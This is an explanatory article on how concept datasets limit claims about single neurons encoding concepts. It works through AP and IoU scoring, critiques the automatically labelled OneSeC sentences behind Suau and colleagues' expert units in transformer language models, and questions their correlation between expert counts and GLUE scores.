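# How concept datasets limit claims about what neurons encode

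## How labelled examples are used to match neurons to concepts

A concept neuron is a single component of a neural network whose activity tracks a recognisable property of the input, such as a dog in a photograph or a French noun in a sentence. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, have reported concept neurons in both image and language models. If the reports are right, people can understand parts of a network's workings one neuron at a time, and perhaps adjust them.

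Training sets the strengths of a network's connections automatically, so researchers have to infer what a neuron responds to from the inputs that activate it. They often use a concept dataset, a set of inputs that are each labelled for whether they contain a given concept. The inputs that contain it are the positives and the rest are the negatives. A neuron that is active on the positives and quiet on the negatives becomes a candidate for encoding the concept.

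A researcher might report that a neuron detects the financial sense of the word "bank", but the neuron might also respond to river banks, or to any sentence about money. Whether she notices depends on which sentences are in her dataset and whether they are labelled correctly.

### From many activations to one number

*Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, a survey of this work (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021), defines a neuron as one output dimension of any network component. A layer of BERT base, a language model Google released in 2018, has 768 of them. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a neuron outputs one number, its activation, at each token. Each neuron therefore has twelve activations for a twelve-token sentence, but the dataset usually has one label for the whole sentence.

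Researchers pool a neuron's activations across each sentence into a single number. In *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020) keep only the highest activation, while other researchers take the average. Both methods discard where in the sentence the neuron was active. If the bank neuron peaks on "mortgage" in a sentence that also contains "bank", its pooled score is the same as if the peak had been on "bank". In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched seven language models for neurons that match over 100 features. They similarly warn that after pooling over whole sequences, a neuron for French nouns and a neuron for French verbs both look like neurons for French.

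In many image models, a neuron produces a grid of activations, one for each region of the picture. Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2017) turns this grid into a mask by keeping only the strongest activations. The researcher then compares the mask with the regions labelled "plane" or "sky" in the dataset. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) describe the usual cut-off, which keeps the top 0.5% of the neuron's activations across the dataset, and report that lowering it favours some categories of label over others.

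### Scoring the bank neuron on ten sentences

Here are ten invented sentences with invented pooled activations, strongest first. Four are positives.

| | Sentence | Activation | Financial "bank"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bank raised its mortgage rates. | 9.2 | yes |
| 2 | She asked her bank for a loan. | 8.7 | yes |
| 3 | He dropped his wallet and some coins on the river bank. | 7.9 | no |
| 4 | The bank closes at noon on Fridays. | 6.5 | yes |
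| 5 | The tax office refunded the fee. | 5.8 | no |
| 6 | My cousin works at a bank. | 4.1 | yes |
| 7 | Willows grew along the bank. | 3.3 | no |
| 8 | The train left Leeds at six. | 2.0 | no |
| 9 | Rain fell all afternoon. | 1.4 | no |
| 10 | The cat slept on the chair. | 0.6 | no |

Count the neuron as active above 5. It is then active on five sentences. Three are positives (true positives, TP = 3), and two are not, the dropped coins and the tax refund (false positives, FP = 2). The cousin's job is a positive that the neuron misses (false negatives, FN = 1). Four measures follow from these counts:

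- Precision is the share of active sentences that are positives: TP / (TP + FP) = 3/5 = 0.60.
- Recall is the share of positives on which the neuron is active: TP / (TP + FN) = 3/4 = 0.75.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67.
- Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap between active sentences and positives, divided by everything in either group: TP / (TP + FP + FN) = 3/6 = 0.50.

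For images, IoU counts pixels instead of sentences and sums them over the whole dataset. F1 equals 2 × IoU / (IoU + 1), as Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, so the two measures rank any set of neurons in the same order.

Average precision (AP) needs no cut-off. It is the mean of the precision values at each positive in the ranking. Here those values are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/6, so AP is 0.85. This is the area under the precision-recall curve, the sum of (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) × Pᵢ, where Pᵢ and Rᵢ are precision and recall at the i-th step down the ranking. A perfect ranking gives an AP of 1. A random ranking of a large dataset gives an AP close to the share of positives, so an AP of 0.6 is poor if 60% of the sentences are positives but impressive if 1% are.

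Neither precision nor recall is much use alone. Oikarinen and colleagues give an example with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that is active only on the dogs and the cat. For the label "animal", precision is perfect because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal, but recall is only 0.5. For "dog", recall is perfect but precision is 0.67. Only "pet" gives an IoU of 1. Gurnee and colleagues use such differences between precision and recall as a diagnosis, since high precision with low recall can mean that the neuron responds to something narrower than the concept, and low precision with high recall can mean that it responds to something broader.

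Papers differ in how they use the terms precision and recall. Suau and colleagues treat the neuron as the classifier and the label as the truth, as the definitions above do. Oikarinen and colleagues mostly treat the label as the prediction and the neuron as the truth, which swaps precision with recall. They use "inverse AUPRC" for what Suau and colleagues call AP in their work on expert units.

Different measures can also give substantively different results for the same neuron. In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) examined a neuron in ResNet18, an image classifier. The class "ocean" had an IoU of 0 for this neuron, yet ocean scenes were among the nine images that activated it most. A mask keeps only the highest activations in the grid, so a broad, moderate response can be left out of the IoU and still raise an image's average activation.

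Now change one label in the ten sentences and leave the neuron alone.

| Labels | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Mortgage rates (1) marked negative | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Sleeping cat (10) marked positive | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Coins on the river bank (3) marked positive | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

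The error at the top of the ranking lowers AP most, because that sentence counts in every precision value further down. The error in the bottom row is more worrying because it raises all five scores. It is also easy to make, since a rule that labels "bank" as financial whenever a money word appears nearby would mislabel the sentence about dropped coins. The neuron also responds to money words, so the wrong label matches the neuron's response.

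Random label noise, which is unrelated to the content of the input, tends to lower a good neuron's score. Systematic noise follows some feature of the input, so it can raise the score of any neuron that follows the same feature. Adding more sentences reduces the effect of a single labelling mistake but doesn't correct a faulty labelling rule. How much the scores change on real neurons has to be tested, and Oikarinen and colleagues found that many common measures barely change even when the labels change a lot.

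### Starting from the concept or from the neuron

The researcher can begin with the concept, assembling the bank sentences, scoring every neuron in the model on them and keeping the best. Sajjad and colleagues call this neuron search, and *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* is an example. The method's weakness is that some neuron always ranks first, even if none encodes the concept. Suau and colleagues examined 414,720 neurons in GPT-2 Large, a 2019 language model from OpenAI. If none of these neurons had anything to do with banks, about one in 210 would still rank the four positives above the other six sentences by luck, because four positives can occupy 210 different combinations of places in a ranking of ten. Nearly 2,000 neurons would therefore get a perfect score. The actual datasets had at least 100 positives and 100 negatives per concept, which makes a perfect score by luck all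 but impossible, but the best of so many neurons still tends to look better than it is. Scoring that neuron again on fresh sentences corrects for this, and Oikarinen and colleagues ask for the same separation between the data that produce an explanation and the data that test it.

A researcher can also start with the neuron, collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common, which is called concept search. In one early study that Sajjad and colleagues describe, researchers extracted the 20 five-word contexts with the highest activations for each neuron and named the concept by hand. Network Dissection automates the naming by trying every concept in its dataset and keeping the one with the highest IoU. Concept search can produce a name that is too broad. A neuron's strongest examples may all mention banks even though many other sentences about banks don't activate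 it, and a list of the strongest examples omits those sentences. The search also can't identify a concept that is missing from the dataset.

### Five claims about a bank neuron

"This neuron detects the financial sense of *bank*" can mean at least five things, and they need different evidence.

The *separation claim* is that the neuron's activations distinguish the positive examples from the negative ones in this dataset. A high average precision (AP) supports this claim if the labels are right. If the researcher picked the neuron for its score, she also needs to test it on new sentences of the same kind.

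Most readers will take a match between a neuron and a concept as the *encoding claim*, that the neuron responds to the concept itself and not to an accompanying cue, which is a different feature that occurs with the concept in the dataset. Testing this claim takes sentences that separate the concept from its cues, such as sentences with money words but no bank, sentences about river banks with coins on them, and sentences about financial banks with no other trace of finance. Suau and colleagues did part of this test. Their negative examples lack the keyword for what they call sense concepts, and contain it with another meaning for homograph concepts. The best neuron in GPT-2 Large for the financial bank reached an AP of 0.961 against sentences without the word and 0.898 against sentences about sloping ground. The drop is hard to interpret exactly, because these may not be the same neuron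 and the two sets may differ in their share of positives, but it is what one would expect if the word itself had contributed to the higher score. Topic remains a possible cue even for the 0.898 result, since sentences about river banks seldom mention loans.

The *use claim* is that the model's output depends on the neuron when the concept is in play. Scores cannot establish this, because a neuron can track a concept closely without influencing what the model writes. Sajjad and colleagues point to ablation, in which the researcher fixes a neuron's activation at zero or some other value and checks whether the predictions change. Suau and colleagues instead forced the top neurons for a concept to be active while GPT-2 Large generated text. With 60 neurons for "bird" forced on, the model wrote about house sparrows, and with 200 its text ended by repeating the word "bird". These results are evidence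 about groups of neurons. To test the use claim for a single bank neuron, the researcher would have to intervene on that neuron, and on some unrelated ones for comparison.

The *transfer claim* is that the neuron responds to the concept in kinds of data that were not used to find the neuron. A neuron found using encyclopaedia articles would also have to respond to the concept in text messages, contracts or court transcripts. Holding back a tenth of the encyclopaedia sentences does not test this, because they are written in the same way as the rest. The researcher needs new sources, labelled by the same rule as the old ones.

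The *model-level claim* is that the number or quality of a network's concept neurons shows how well the network generalises to other tasks. Suau and colleagues base such a claim on a correlation (r² = 0.833) between the share of concepts for which a model has a sufficiently good neuron and the model's performance on standard language tests. Each model is only one data point, however many neurons it has, so the evidence has to come from many models. These must include some that the researchers did not use to choose their measure.

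### How a concept dataset can fail

Wrong labels are the most obvious fault in a concept dataset. They include missing labels, where an input contains the concept but nobody has marked it. Missing labels are almost inevitable when researchers generate positive examples with an image model and take the negatives from an existing collection, because, as Oikarinen and colleagues note, some of those negatives will also show the concept.

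Easy negatives inflate a neuron's score even when every label is correct. Replacing the sentences about the dropped coins and the tax refund with two more about the weather, on which the neuron barely activates, raises its AP from 0.85 to 1.00. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of choosing negatives with a neuron for politicians. If the dataset contains only the names of politicians and other people, a researcher cannot tell whether the neuron responds to politicians specifically or to anything political. If the negatives are random words, she cannot rule out that it responds to people in general.

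Even carefully chosen negative examples can fail to separate a concept from the cues that accompany it, because some things nearly always occur together. La Rosa and colleagues ask whether a neuron that is active on photographs of planes recognises planes in general or only planes in the sky. Only pictures of planes indoors or on the ground could help answer this, and a dataset may have few of them.

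Combining sources with different labelling conventions also causes problems. WordNet, the dictionary database that Suau and colleagues' sense labels come from, lists a bank as an institution separately from a bank as a building. "The bank closes at noon on Fridays" could fit either sense. If a source that separates the two senses is merged with one that doesn't, identical sentences get opposite labels even though each annotator followed the rules. If one source also supplies most of the positive examples, its style becomes a cue for the concept.

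Narrow coverage is the hardest fault to detect by inspecting the dataset, because every label can be correct and every negative example difficult. A neuron may be polysemantic, which Gurnee and colleagues define as activating for several unrelated features, so the bank neuron might also respond to Portuguese verbs and to brackets in computer code. A dataset of English sentences about money and rivers contains neither, so the neuron would appear to detect only one concept.

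## Expert units in transformers and the automatically labelled sentences behind them

Wrong labels, easy negatives and narrow coverage can all affect the dataset that Suau and colleagues assembled in 2020. They were looking for neurons in transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and wanted at least a hundred example sentences for each of more than a thousand word meanings. Labelling so many by hand is slow and expensive, so they took the sentences from OneSeC, a collection in which a program had chosen the meanings. In their section on limitations, they call the dataset "weakly annotated" and mention inconsistencies inherited from OneSeC. They do not estimate there how many labels are wrong or how the errors affect the scores, but OneSeC's procedure and the scores in the paper's appendix provide a good deal of evidence about both.

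### The search for expert units

Every OneSeC sentence has one marked noun labelled with one WordNet sense. For each sense with enough sentences, Suau and colleagues used those sentences as positives. They built 1,344 sense concepts, whose negatives are sentences with a different marked noun, and 297 homograph concepts, whose negatives have the same marked noun in a different sense. Each concept has between 100 and 1,000 positives and between 100 and 1,000 negatives. The average total is about 1,500 sentences per concept, or roughly 2.5 million for the whole dataset.

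A transformer is a stack of similar blocks. GPT-2 Large has 36, and Suau and colleagues recorded 11,520 neurons in each, for a total of 414,720 candidates. Computing the AP of every neuron for every concept produces about 680 million values. A concept's score is its highest AP across all neurons.

A neuron counts as an expert unit for a concept if its AP exceeds a threshold. The researchers used a threshold of 0.95 to map where experts lie in the network. To compare models, they used 0.997 for sense concepts and 0.985 for homographs, because these values gave the strongest correlation with the models' results on other language tasks.

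The appendix lists the best AP in GPT-2 Large for every concept. By a count of those lists, 1,316 of the 1,344 sense concepts score above 0.90, compared with only 56 of the 297 homographs. Homograph scores range from 0.2936 for two senses of "surprise" to 0.9984 for two senses of "killer". RoBERTa-Large, a version of BERT with a different training procedure and more data, shows the same pattern. At the stricter thresholds, GPT-2 Large has experts for 202 sense concepts and 10 homographs, and none of the ten models tested has experts for more than 17 homographs.

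Suau and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of distinguishing two meanings of one word, and suggest that a homograph may need a set of neurons instead of a single one. They may be right, but the two kinds of concept also differ in how much their scores depend on OneSeC having chosen the correct meaning.

### How OneSeC chooses a meaning

*Just "OneSeC" for Producing Multilingual Sense-Annotated Data* (Scarlini, Pasini and Navigli, 2019) describes a method for producing training data for word sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which dictionary meaning a word has in a given context. The method assumes that a noun has the same meaning on every page in a Wikipedia category where it appears, which the paper calls One Sense per Wikipedia Category. "Spring" should therefore mean the season throughout the category *Seasons* and the coiled metal device throughout *Mechanics*.

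The program works on one noun and one category at a time:

1. It collects every sentence on the category's pages that contains the noun, and counts the other content words in those sentences.
2. It compares the resulting word list, most frequent words first, with a list for each possible meaning of the noun. The second kind of list comes from NASARI, a resource that uses Wikipedia pages to score how characteristic a word is of a concept.
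3. It gives the noun the meaning whose list matches best, and applies that meaning to the noun throughout the category.
4. It draws example sentences for each meaning from the categories that match it most closely, using a language model to favour fluent ones.

The match in the third step is a weighted overlap (WO):

WO = ln(n + 1) × [Σ 1/(r₁ + r₂)] ÷ [Σ 1/(2i)]

In this formula, n is the number of words on both lists, and r₁ and r₂ are a shared word's ranks on the two lists. The first sum covers all the shared words, and the second runs from i = 1 to n, which scales the result so that two identically ordered lists score 1 before the logarithm is applied. Scarlini and colleagues illustrate the measure with a category about animals, whose word list begins mouse, cat, animal, vehicle, rodent, mice, mammal. The list for the animal meaning of "mouse" shares six of these words. The ratio of the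 two sums is 0.93, and multiplying by ln 7 gives 1.80. The list for the computer device shares only "mouse" itself, which is first on both lists, so the ratio is 1.00. Multiplying by ln 2 gives 0.69, so the program chooses the animal meaning, whereas without the logarithm it would have chosen the device.

OneSeC does not check which meaning fits each individual sentence. If a page about the seasons mentions a mountain spring, OneSeC will label it as the season. In the published example for "spring" in *Seasons*, the season scores 0.63, a natural flow of water 0.10 and an upward movement 0.08. These scores measure how similar the word lists are, not how often each meaning occurs.

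OneSeC's sampling step also affects the concept datasets. It draws up to K/iᶻ sentences for a noun's i-th most common meaning. For English, Scarlini and colleagues set K to 700 and z to 2.1, which allows 700 sentences for the most common meaning, 163 for the second and 70 for the third. If the data that Suau and colleagues downloaded followed these settings, the third meaning would usually have fallen below their minimum of 100 sentences, and for many homographs they would have compared about 163 sentences with about 700.

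### An indirect test of the labels

Scarlini and colleagues trained an existing disambiguation system on OneSeC and tested it on the nouns in five hand-labelled test sets. It reached an F1 of 69.0, compared with 70.4 when they trained it on SemCor, a corpus with more than 200,000 hand-assigned senses, and 67.6 for always guessing the most common meaning. They did not report checking a sample of OneSeC's labels by hand.

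This is a good result for data that no person had labelled, and the difference from SemCor was not statistically significant. But the test is a weak check on the labels, because only 2.8 points separate guessing from training on hand-labelled data, which leaves little room for label errors to show. The system also fell back on the most common meaning when it had no answer of its own. Without the fallback, OneSeC scored 64.9 to SemCor's 63.8, but only because it answered more questions. Its recall was higher (62.8 against 59.9) and its precision slightly lower (67.3 against 68.3). One of the five test sets was also used to choose K and z, which may have raised the overall score a little.

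A system that learns from hundreds of sentences can learn despite some random label errors, and it makes many mistakes even when the labels are good, as the SemCor result shows. An F1 of 69.0 therefore does not mean that 31% of the labels are wrong.

*A Short Survey on Sense-Annotated Corpora* (Pasini and Camacho-Collados, 2018), which appeared before OneSeC, reports direct estimates of precision for some other automatically labelled corpora. The estimates are over 90% for a corpus that extends Wikipedia's own links, and over 80% for two others, one built from dictionary definitions and one from European Parliament proceedings. By analogy, an error rate of 10% or 20% for OneSeC would be unsurprising, but the true rate could be lower or higher. An average over a whole corpus may also overstate accuracy on homographs, because it includes names and nouns with only one listed meaning, which are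 hard to label wrongly. The survey notes that the dictionary corpus contains many such names.

A larger edition followed, with 8.8 million labelled English nouns. Scarlini, Pasini and Navigli (2020) again trained a disambiguation system to assess its quality, and report the same English F1 of 69.0 in *Sense-Annotated Corpora for Word Sense Disambiguation in Multiple Languages and Domains*.

### Sense concepts reward a keyword detector

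OneSeC's mistakes about word meaning barely affect the scores for sense concepts. If OneSeC labels a sentence about one kind of oil as being about another, the sentence still contains the word "oil", and few of the negative sentences do. A neuron that responds to "oil" in any meaning will therefore separate the positive sentences from the negative ones almost perfectly.

The scores in the appendix are consistent with such neurons. In each row below, the first two columns give the best AP for distinguishing sentences that use a noun in each of two meanings from sentences with other marked nouns. The last column gives the best AP for telling the two meanings apart.

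| Noun | One meaning | Other meaning | Homograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| oil | 0.9997 | 0.9997 | 0.8787 |
| inspiration | 1.0000 | 0.9998 | 0.4088 |
| market | 0.9957 | 0.9920 | 0.5240 |

For "inspiration", the scores against other nouns are as good as perfect, and yet no neuron separates the two labelled meanings well.

Wrong labels can cause the search to select a keyword detector over a true sense detector. Suppose a sense concept has equal numbers of positives and negatives, and 10% of the positives use the word in another meaning. A neuron that responds only to the correct meaning is inactive on those sentences, so they are scattered among the negatives in its ranking, and its AP is about 0.97. A neuron that responds to the word in any meaning scores 1.00. Suau and colleagues keep the neuron with the highest AP, so they would pick the keyword detector.

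Among the sense concepts, "time" has the lowest score, 0.7439, and "year", "use", "work", "man", "state" and "world" are all below 0.90. The paper describes the negatives as sentences without the keyword, but according to the appendix the researchers chose them by their marked noun, so a negative for "time" may contain "time" elsewhere in the sentence. This would lower a keyword detector's score most for very common words. It can't fully explain the low scores, because "ringer" and "canon" are also near the bottom.

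The experts' locations in the network also fit the keyword explanation. At the 0.95 threshold, Suau and colleagues found more sense concepts in the early layers of GPT-2 Large than in the later layers, and few homographs in the first blocks. A transformer receives each token's identity as input, but must combine it with the surrounding text to determine a meaning.

None of this proves that the best neuron for "oil" responds to the word alone. Testing that would require scoring the neuron on the homograph sentences.

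### Homograph labels follow the topic of the page

A keyword detector cannot do well on a homograph, because both sets of sentences contain the keyword. But OneSeC chose the meaning from the page's category, so the two sets also differ in topic. For the animal meaning of "mouse", the best-matching categories in the paper by Scarlini and colleagues include *Mice*, *Rodents* and *Invasive mammal species*. For the device, they include *Computing input devices*, *Pointing devices* and *Computer connectors*. A neuron that responds to "keyboard", "cable" or computing in general would separate these sentences without representing the meaning of "mouse". Using only the neuron's highest activation in each sentence makes this easier, since that activation can occur on any word.

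A page on pointing devices might contain the sentence "The cable at the back reminded the engineers of a mouse." Here "mouse" refers to the animal, but OneSeC would label it as the device, which is the same kind of error as the mislabelled coins on the river bank. A topic detector's output would match that label, but a sense detector would get a lower AP because it correctly identified the animal.

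The sampling rule narrows the range of topics further. OneSeC takes sentences from a meaning's categories in proportion to 1/rank, so the best-matching category contributes twice as many as the second and ten times as many as the tenth. If a meaning has 100 categories with enough sentences in each, the top category supplies 19% of the examples and the top ten supply 56%.

Across the appendix, homographs with meanings from different fields often score well. The best neuron reaches 0.9972 for "suspension" as a temporary stop against "suspension" as a mixture of particles in a fluid, and 0.9911 for "lead" the metal against a lead in a race. The two meanings of "market", which WordNet defines as the world of commercial activity and the customers for a product, reach only 0.5240. Neurons that detect topics would produce this pattern, but so would neurons that detect senses, because closely related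 meanings are harder to distinguish by any method, including OneSeC. Two lists of words about buying and selling will look much alike, so OneSeC's choice between the meanings may be close to arbitrary, and even experts disagree over distinctions this fine.

OneSeC works as well as it does because topic is a useful guide to a word's meaning in ordinary text. A language model may also rely on topic. To support the encoding claim, the dataset therefore needs sentences in which the topic suggests the wrong meaning, but OneSeC would tend to mislabel those sentences.

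### How wrong labels cap a homograph score

Random labelling errors lower a good neuron's score by an amount that is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a homograph has equal numbers of labelled positives and negatives, and a random share e of the labels on each side is wrong. Suppose also that a neuron is active only when the word has the target meaning. Ranking the sentences by the neuron's activation then places all those with the target meaning above all the others, in random order within each half.

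In the top half, a fraction 1 − e of the sentences are labelled positive, so the precision stays at 1 − e throughout. This half also contains a fraction 1 − e of all the positive labels, so it contributes (1 − e)² to the AP.

The remaining share e of the positive labels is spread through the bottom half. At a fraction y of the way down that half, the precision is (1 − e + ey)/(1 + y). Averaging this over y from 0 to 1 gives (1 − e) ln 2 + e(1 − ln 2). Adding the two contributions gives

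AP = (1 − e)² + e[(1 − e) ln 2 + e(1 − ln 2)]

which simplifies to 1 − 1.307e + 0.614e². With 10% of the labels wrong, a perfect detector scores 0.875. To reach 0.985, the threshold that Suau and colleagues set for homographs, it needs an error rate of about 1.15% or less. The best neuron for the financial bank against sloping ground scored 0.898, which is what a perfect detector would score if 8% of the labels were wrong.

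Unequal sides change the result considerably. The table gives the expected AP of a perfect detector for equal sides and for sides of 163 and 700 sentences, the numbers that OneSeC's settings allow for a noun's two most common meanings. The last row gives the AP of a random ranking.

| Wrong labels on each side | Equal sides | 163 positives, 700 negatives | 700 positives, 163 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
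| 1% | 0.987 | 0.953 | 0.997 |
| 5% | 0.936 | 0.793 | 0.983 |
| 10% | 0.875 | 0.642 | 0.966 |
| 20% | 0.763 | 0.442 | 0.930 |
| Random ranking | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.81 |

The middle column falls quickly because negatives far outnumber positives, so even a small error rate can mislabel many sentences relative to the number of positives. At a 10% error rate, 70 of the 700 negatives actually have the positive meaning. The perfect detector ranks them at the top with the 147 correctly labelled positives, so about a third of these top sentences are counted as false positives.

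A homograph score of 0.64 could therefore come from a neuron that separates the two meanings perfectly or, if most of the sentences are positives, from one that does little better than chance. The appendix lists the scores without the share of positives, so readers cannot tell which is the case or safely compare one homograph with another. The score for "surprise" implies that positives make up no more than about 29% of its dataset, because the best of more than 400,000 neurons should do at least as well as a random ranking.

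The cap assumes that labelling errors are random. A neuron that detects topic can exceed it if the errors depend on the page's topic, and with so many neurons to choose from, one can exceed it slightly by luck. So if a homograph passes the 0.985 threshold in a dataset with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, either its labels contain very few errors or the neuron's responses match some of them.

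A model can score low on a homograph even if it has the concept. The labels may be wrong, there may be few positive examples, or the model may use several neurons together to distinguish the meanings, as Suau and colleagues suggest. Relabelling a few hundred sentences by hand would help to distinguish labelling errors from the use of several neurons.

### Overlapping experts

Suau and colleagues have other reasons for thinking that their neurons follow meaning, one being that related concepts share neurons. For each concept, they took the 1% of neurons in RoBERTa-Large with the highest AP, about 2,200 of 221,184, and measured the overlap (IoU) between the groups for different concepts. "Chair" in the sense of a seat overlaps most with "table" (0.458), "bed" (0.361) and "cup" (0.341). "Chair" in the sense of a professorship overlaps with quite different concepts, including "fellow" (0.371),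 "director" (0.297) and "administration" (0.243).

Two random groups of this size would have an IoU of about 0.005, so the overlaps are much larger than chance would produce. The two lists for "chair" have different neighbours, so these groups do not consist only of neurons for the word "chair". But RoBERTa-Large has a median of only seven neurons per sense concept above the 0.95 threshold, far fewer than these groups contain, so the overlap is mostly evidence about neurons that would not qualify as experts. An IoU of 0.458 means that 63% of the top neurons for "chair" are also top neurons for "table", which suggests that the shared neurons respond to something broader, such as furniture or household scenes.

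Topic would explain the neighbours at least as well as dictionary meaning does. The paper's table defines the sense of "fellow" that overlaps with the professorship as a friend who is often in someone's company. A professorship has much more to do with university fellows than with friends, so the most likely explanations are that OneSeC put academic fellows under the wrong sense or that the neurons respond to academic text. Similarly, "suspension" in the sense of a temporary stop overlaps with "recovery", "season", "prospect" and "attempt". The definitions of these words have little in common, but the words often appear together in writing about sport.

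The closest neighbour of "chair" in the sense of a professorship is the homograph concept that contrasts this sense with the seat, with an IoU of 0.575. Suau and colleagues find this interesting, but both concepts draw their positive sentences from the same pool, so some overlap follows from how the datasets were built.

### Forcing the neurons on, and switching them off

Steering is stronger evidence because it tests how the neurons affect the model's output. Besides the bird example, Suau and colleagues forced neurons for two senses of "lead" to be active. With 50 neurons for a lead in a race, GPT-2 Large continued "Once upon a time" with a competitor who starts at the front and reaches the podium. With 100 neurons for the metal, it wrote about nickel, zinc, copper and chrome. Neither continuation contains the word "lead".

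If the forced neurons had all been keyword detectors for "lead", the two groups should have had similar effects. They did not, so at least some of the neurons encode more than the word. But topic could still explain both results, because neurons for motor racing and for metallurgy would produce the same continuations. A researcher could test this by generating many continuations and counting how often the model mentions lead itself rather than metals in general. She could also force on neurons found with sentences about metals that never mention lead. If those worked equally well, the original result would not be evidence that the neurons encode anything specific to lead.

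Keyword neurons also seem to play a part. For a sense of "work" whose best neuron had an AP of only 0.8508, forcing 100 neurons on made the model repeat "work" over and over. Suau and colleagues present this as a failure caused by poor experts, but neurons that promote the word itself would have the same effect.

In a later paper, *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2022) switched on the top 30 neurons for "man" after "The nurse said that", and the top 30 for "woman" after "The doctor said that", and measured how often the model continued with "he" or "she". They did the same with lower-ranked groups of 30 and with ten random groups. The top 30 had the largest effect for both prompts. The effect tended to weaken further down the ranking, though it occasionally rose, so a high AP does help to find groups of neurons that influence the output.

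The same experiments are evidence against a pure keyword explanation. Across 1,037 prompts about people in various occupations, GPT-2 Medium wrote male and female pronouns equally often when the researchers forced on a median of about 15 neurons for "woman" or 4 for "man". At those settings, the words "woman" and "man" appeared hardly more often than usual. But sentences about women also contain "she" and "her". A neuron that peaks on female pronouns could therefore rank high for "woman", and forcing it on could produce "she" directly.

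Forcing also gives only limited evidence for the use claim. Suau and colleagues hold each neuron at the average of its highest activations in the positive sentences, a level it may reach at only one token in an ordinary sentence. The model could respond to this unusual state without depending on these neurons when it writes about the concept normally. They also tried setting the neurons to zero and found that this was not an effective way to remove a concept, but they mention the result only briefly in their discussion of limitations, without figures. Zeroing may have been ineffective because other neurons carry the same information, or because zero is not the usual value of these neurons when the concept is absent, in which case setting them to zero would not switch them off.

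The 2022 paper again takes its sentences from OneSeC and repeats the warning about its inconsistencies. Suau and colleagues chose OneSeC partly because its sentences come from Wikipedia, which was not in the training data of the GPT-2 models they studied, so the neurons were unlikely to be responding to memorised sentences. But every example they used to find the neurons therefore came from an encyclopaedia, so the AP scores cannot support the transfer claim.

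## Whether counting expert units measures how well a model generalises

Researchers usually find out how well a pre-trained language model will do at other tasks by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on each task, and then testing it. In 2020, Suau and colleagues proposed counting the concepts for which the model has an expert unit instead. If that count predicts the test results, researchers can use a dataset of labelled sentences to avoid much of the training. This model-level claim is the most ambitious one the paper bases on its concept dataset.

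### From expert units to a score for the whole model

Suau and colleagues define a model's concept expertise, X, as the share of concepts whose best AP is at or above a threshold γ:

X(γ) = (concepts whose best AP ≥ γ) ÷ (all concepts)

RoBERTa-Large has experts for 197 sense concepts and 15 homographs at the chosen thresholds. That is 212 of 1,641 concepts, or 12.9%.

The researchers compared these shares with published results on GLUE, a collection of English tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and SQuAD, in which a model answers questions about a passage. They measured the agreement by r², the square of the correlation coefficient. It ranges from 0 to 1 and gives the proportion of the variation in test scores that a straight line through the data accounts for. Squaring removes the sign, so a perfect negative relationship also has an r² of 1.

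They chose γ by trying values from 0.5 to 1 and keeping the one with the highest average r² across the tasks, which was 0.997 for sense concepts and 0.985 for homographs. With these thresholds, expertise has an average r² of 0.833, compared with only 0.408 for the number of parameters in the model and 0.826 for the model's results on the other tasks. Expertise therefore appears to predict a test score about as well as the other test results do.

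### Five models and an adjustable threshold

Suau and colleagues searched ten models for experts but had test scores for only five, so the correlations exclude the three GPT-2 models, RoBERTa-Base and a variant of RoBERTa-Large. In the table below, DistilBERT is a compressed version of BERT, and XLM is a 2019 model from Facebook.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Sense concepts with an expert | Homographs with an expert | Combined share | GLUE score |
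|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 66 | 49 | 17 | 4.02% | 76.8 |
| BERT-Base | 110 | 14 | 17 | 1.89% | 78.3 |
| BERT-Large | 330 | 101 | 17 | 7.19% | 80.5 |
| XLM | 667 | 125 | 16 | 8.59% | 83.1 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 355 | 197 | 15 | 12.92% | 88.5 |

With so few points, r² can be high by chance. If expertise and test scores were unrelated, r² would still average 0.25 with five models, 0.33 with four and 0.50 with three. To be significant at the usual 5% level, r² must exceed about 0.77 with five models, 0.90 with four and 0.99 with three.

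The overall GLUE score passes the level for five models, with an r² of 0.892. Neither version of SQuAD passes the level for its number of models. The first has an r² of 0.850 from four models, and the second has an r² of 0.937 from three. Nine of the 17 test measures in the paper's comparison pass, but these nine results are not independent, because they involve the same few models and several are different scores for the same task.

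The significance levels also assume that the measure was fixed before anyone looked at the test scores. Here the threshold was chosen by trying different settings and keeping the one whose counts best fitted those scores, so some of the 0.833 is due to the search. Model size and the results on other tasks had no adjustable setting, so the comparison with them is a little unfair.

Suau and colleagues checked the thresholds for robustness. They split the tasks at random into groups of 60% and 40%, chose a threshold on each group, and repeated this ten times. The two thresholds typically differed by 0.0004 for sense concepts and 0.0028 for homographs. This is good evidence that the choice doesn't depend on particular tasks. But both groups contain the same models, and most of the tasks rank those models similarly, so the two groups carry much the same information. To find out whether a threshold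 of 0.997 works in general, they would have had to test it on models that weren't used to choose it.

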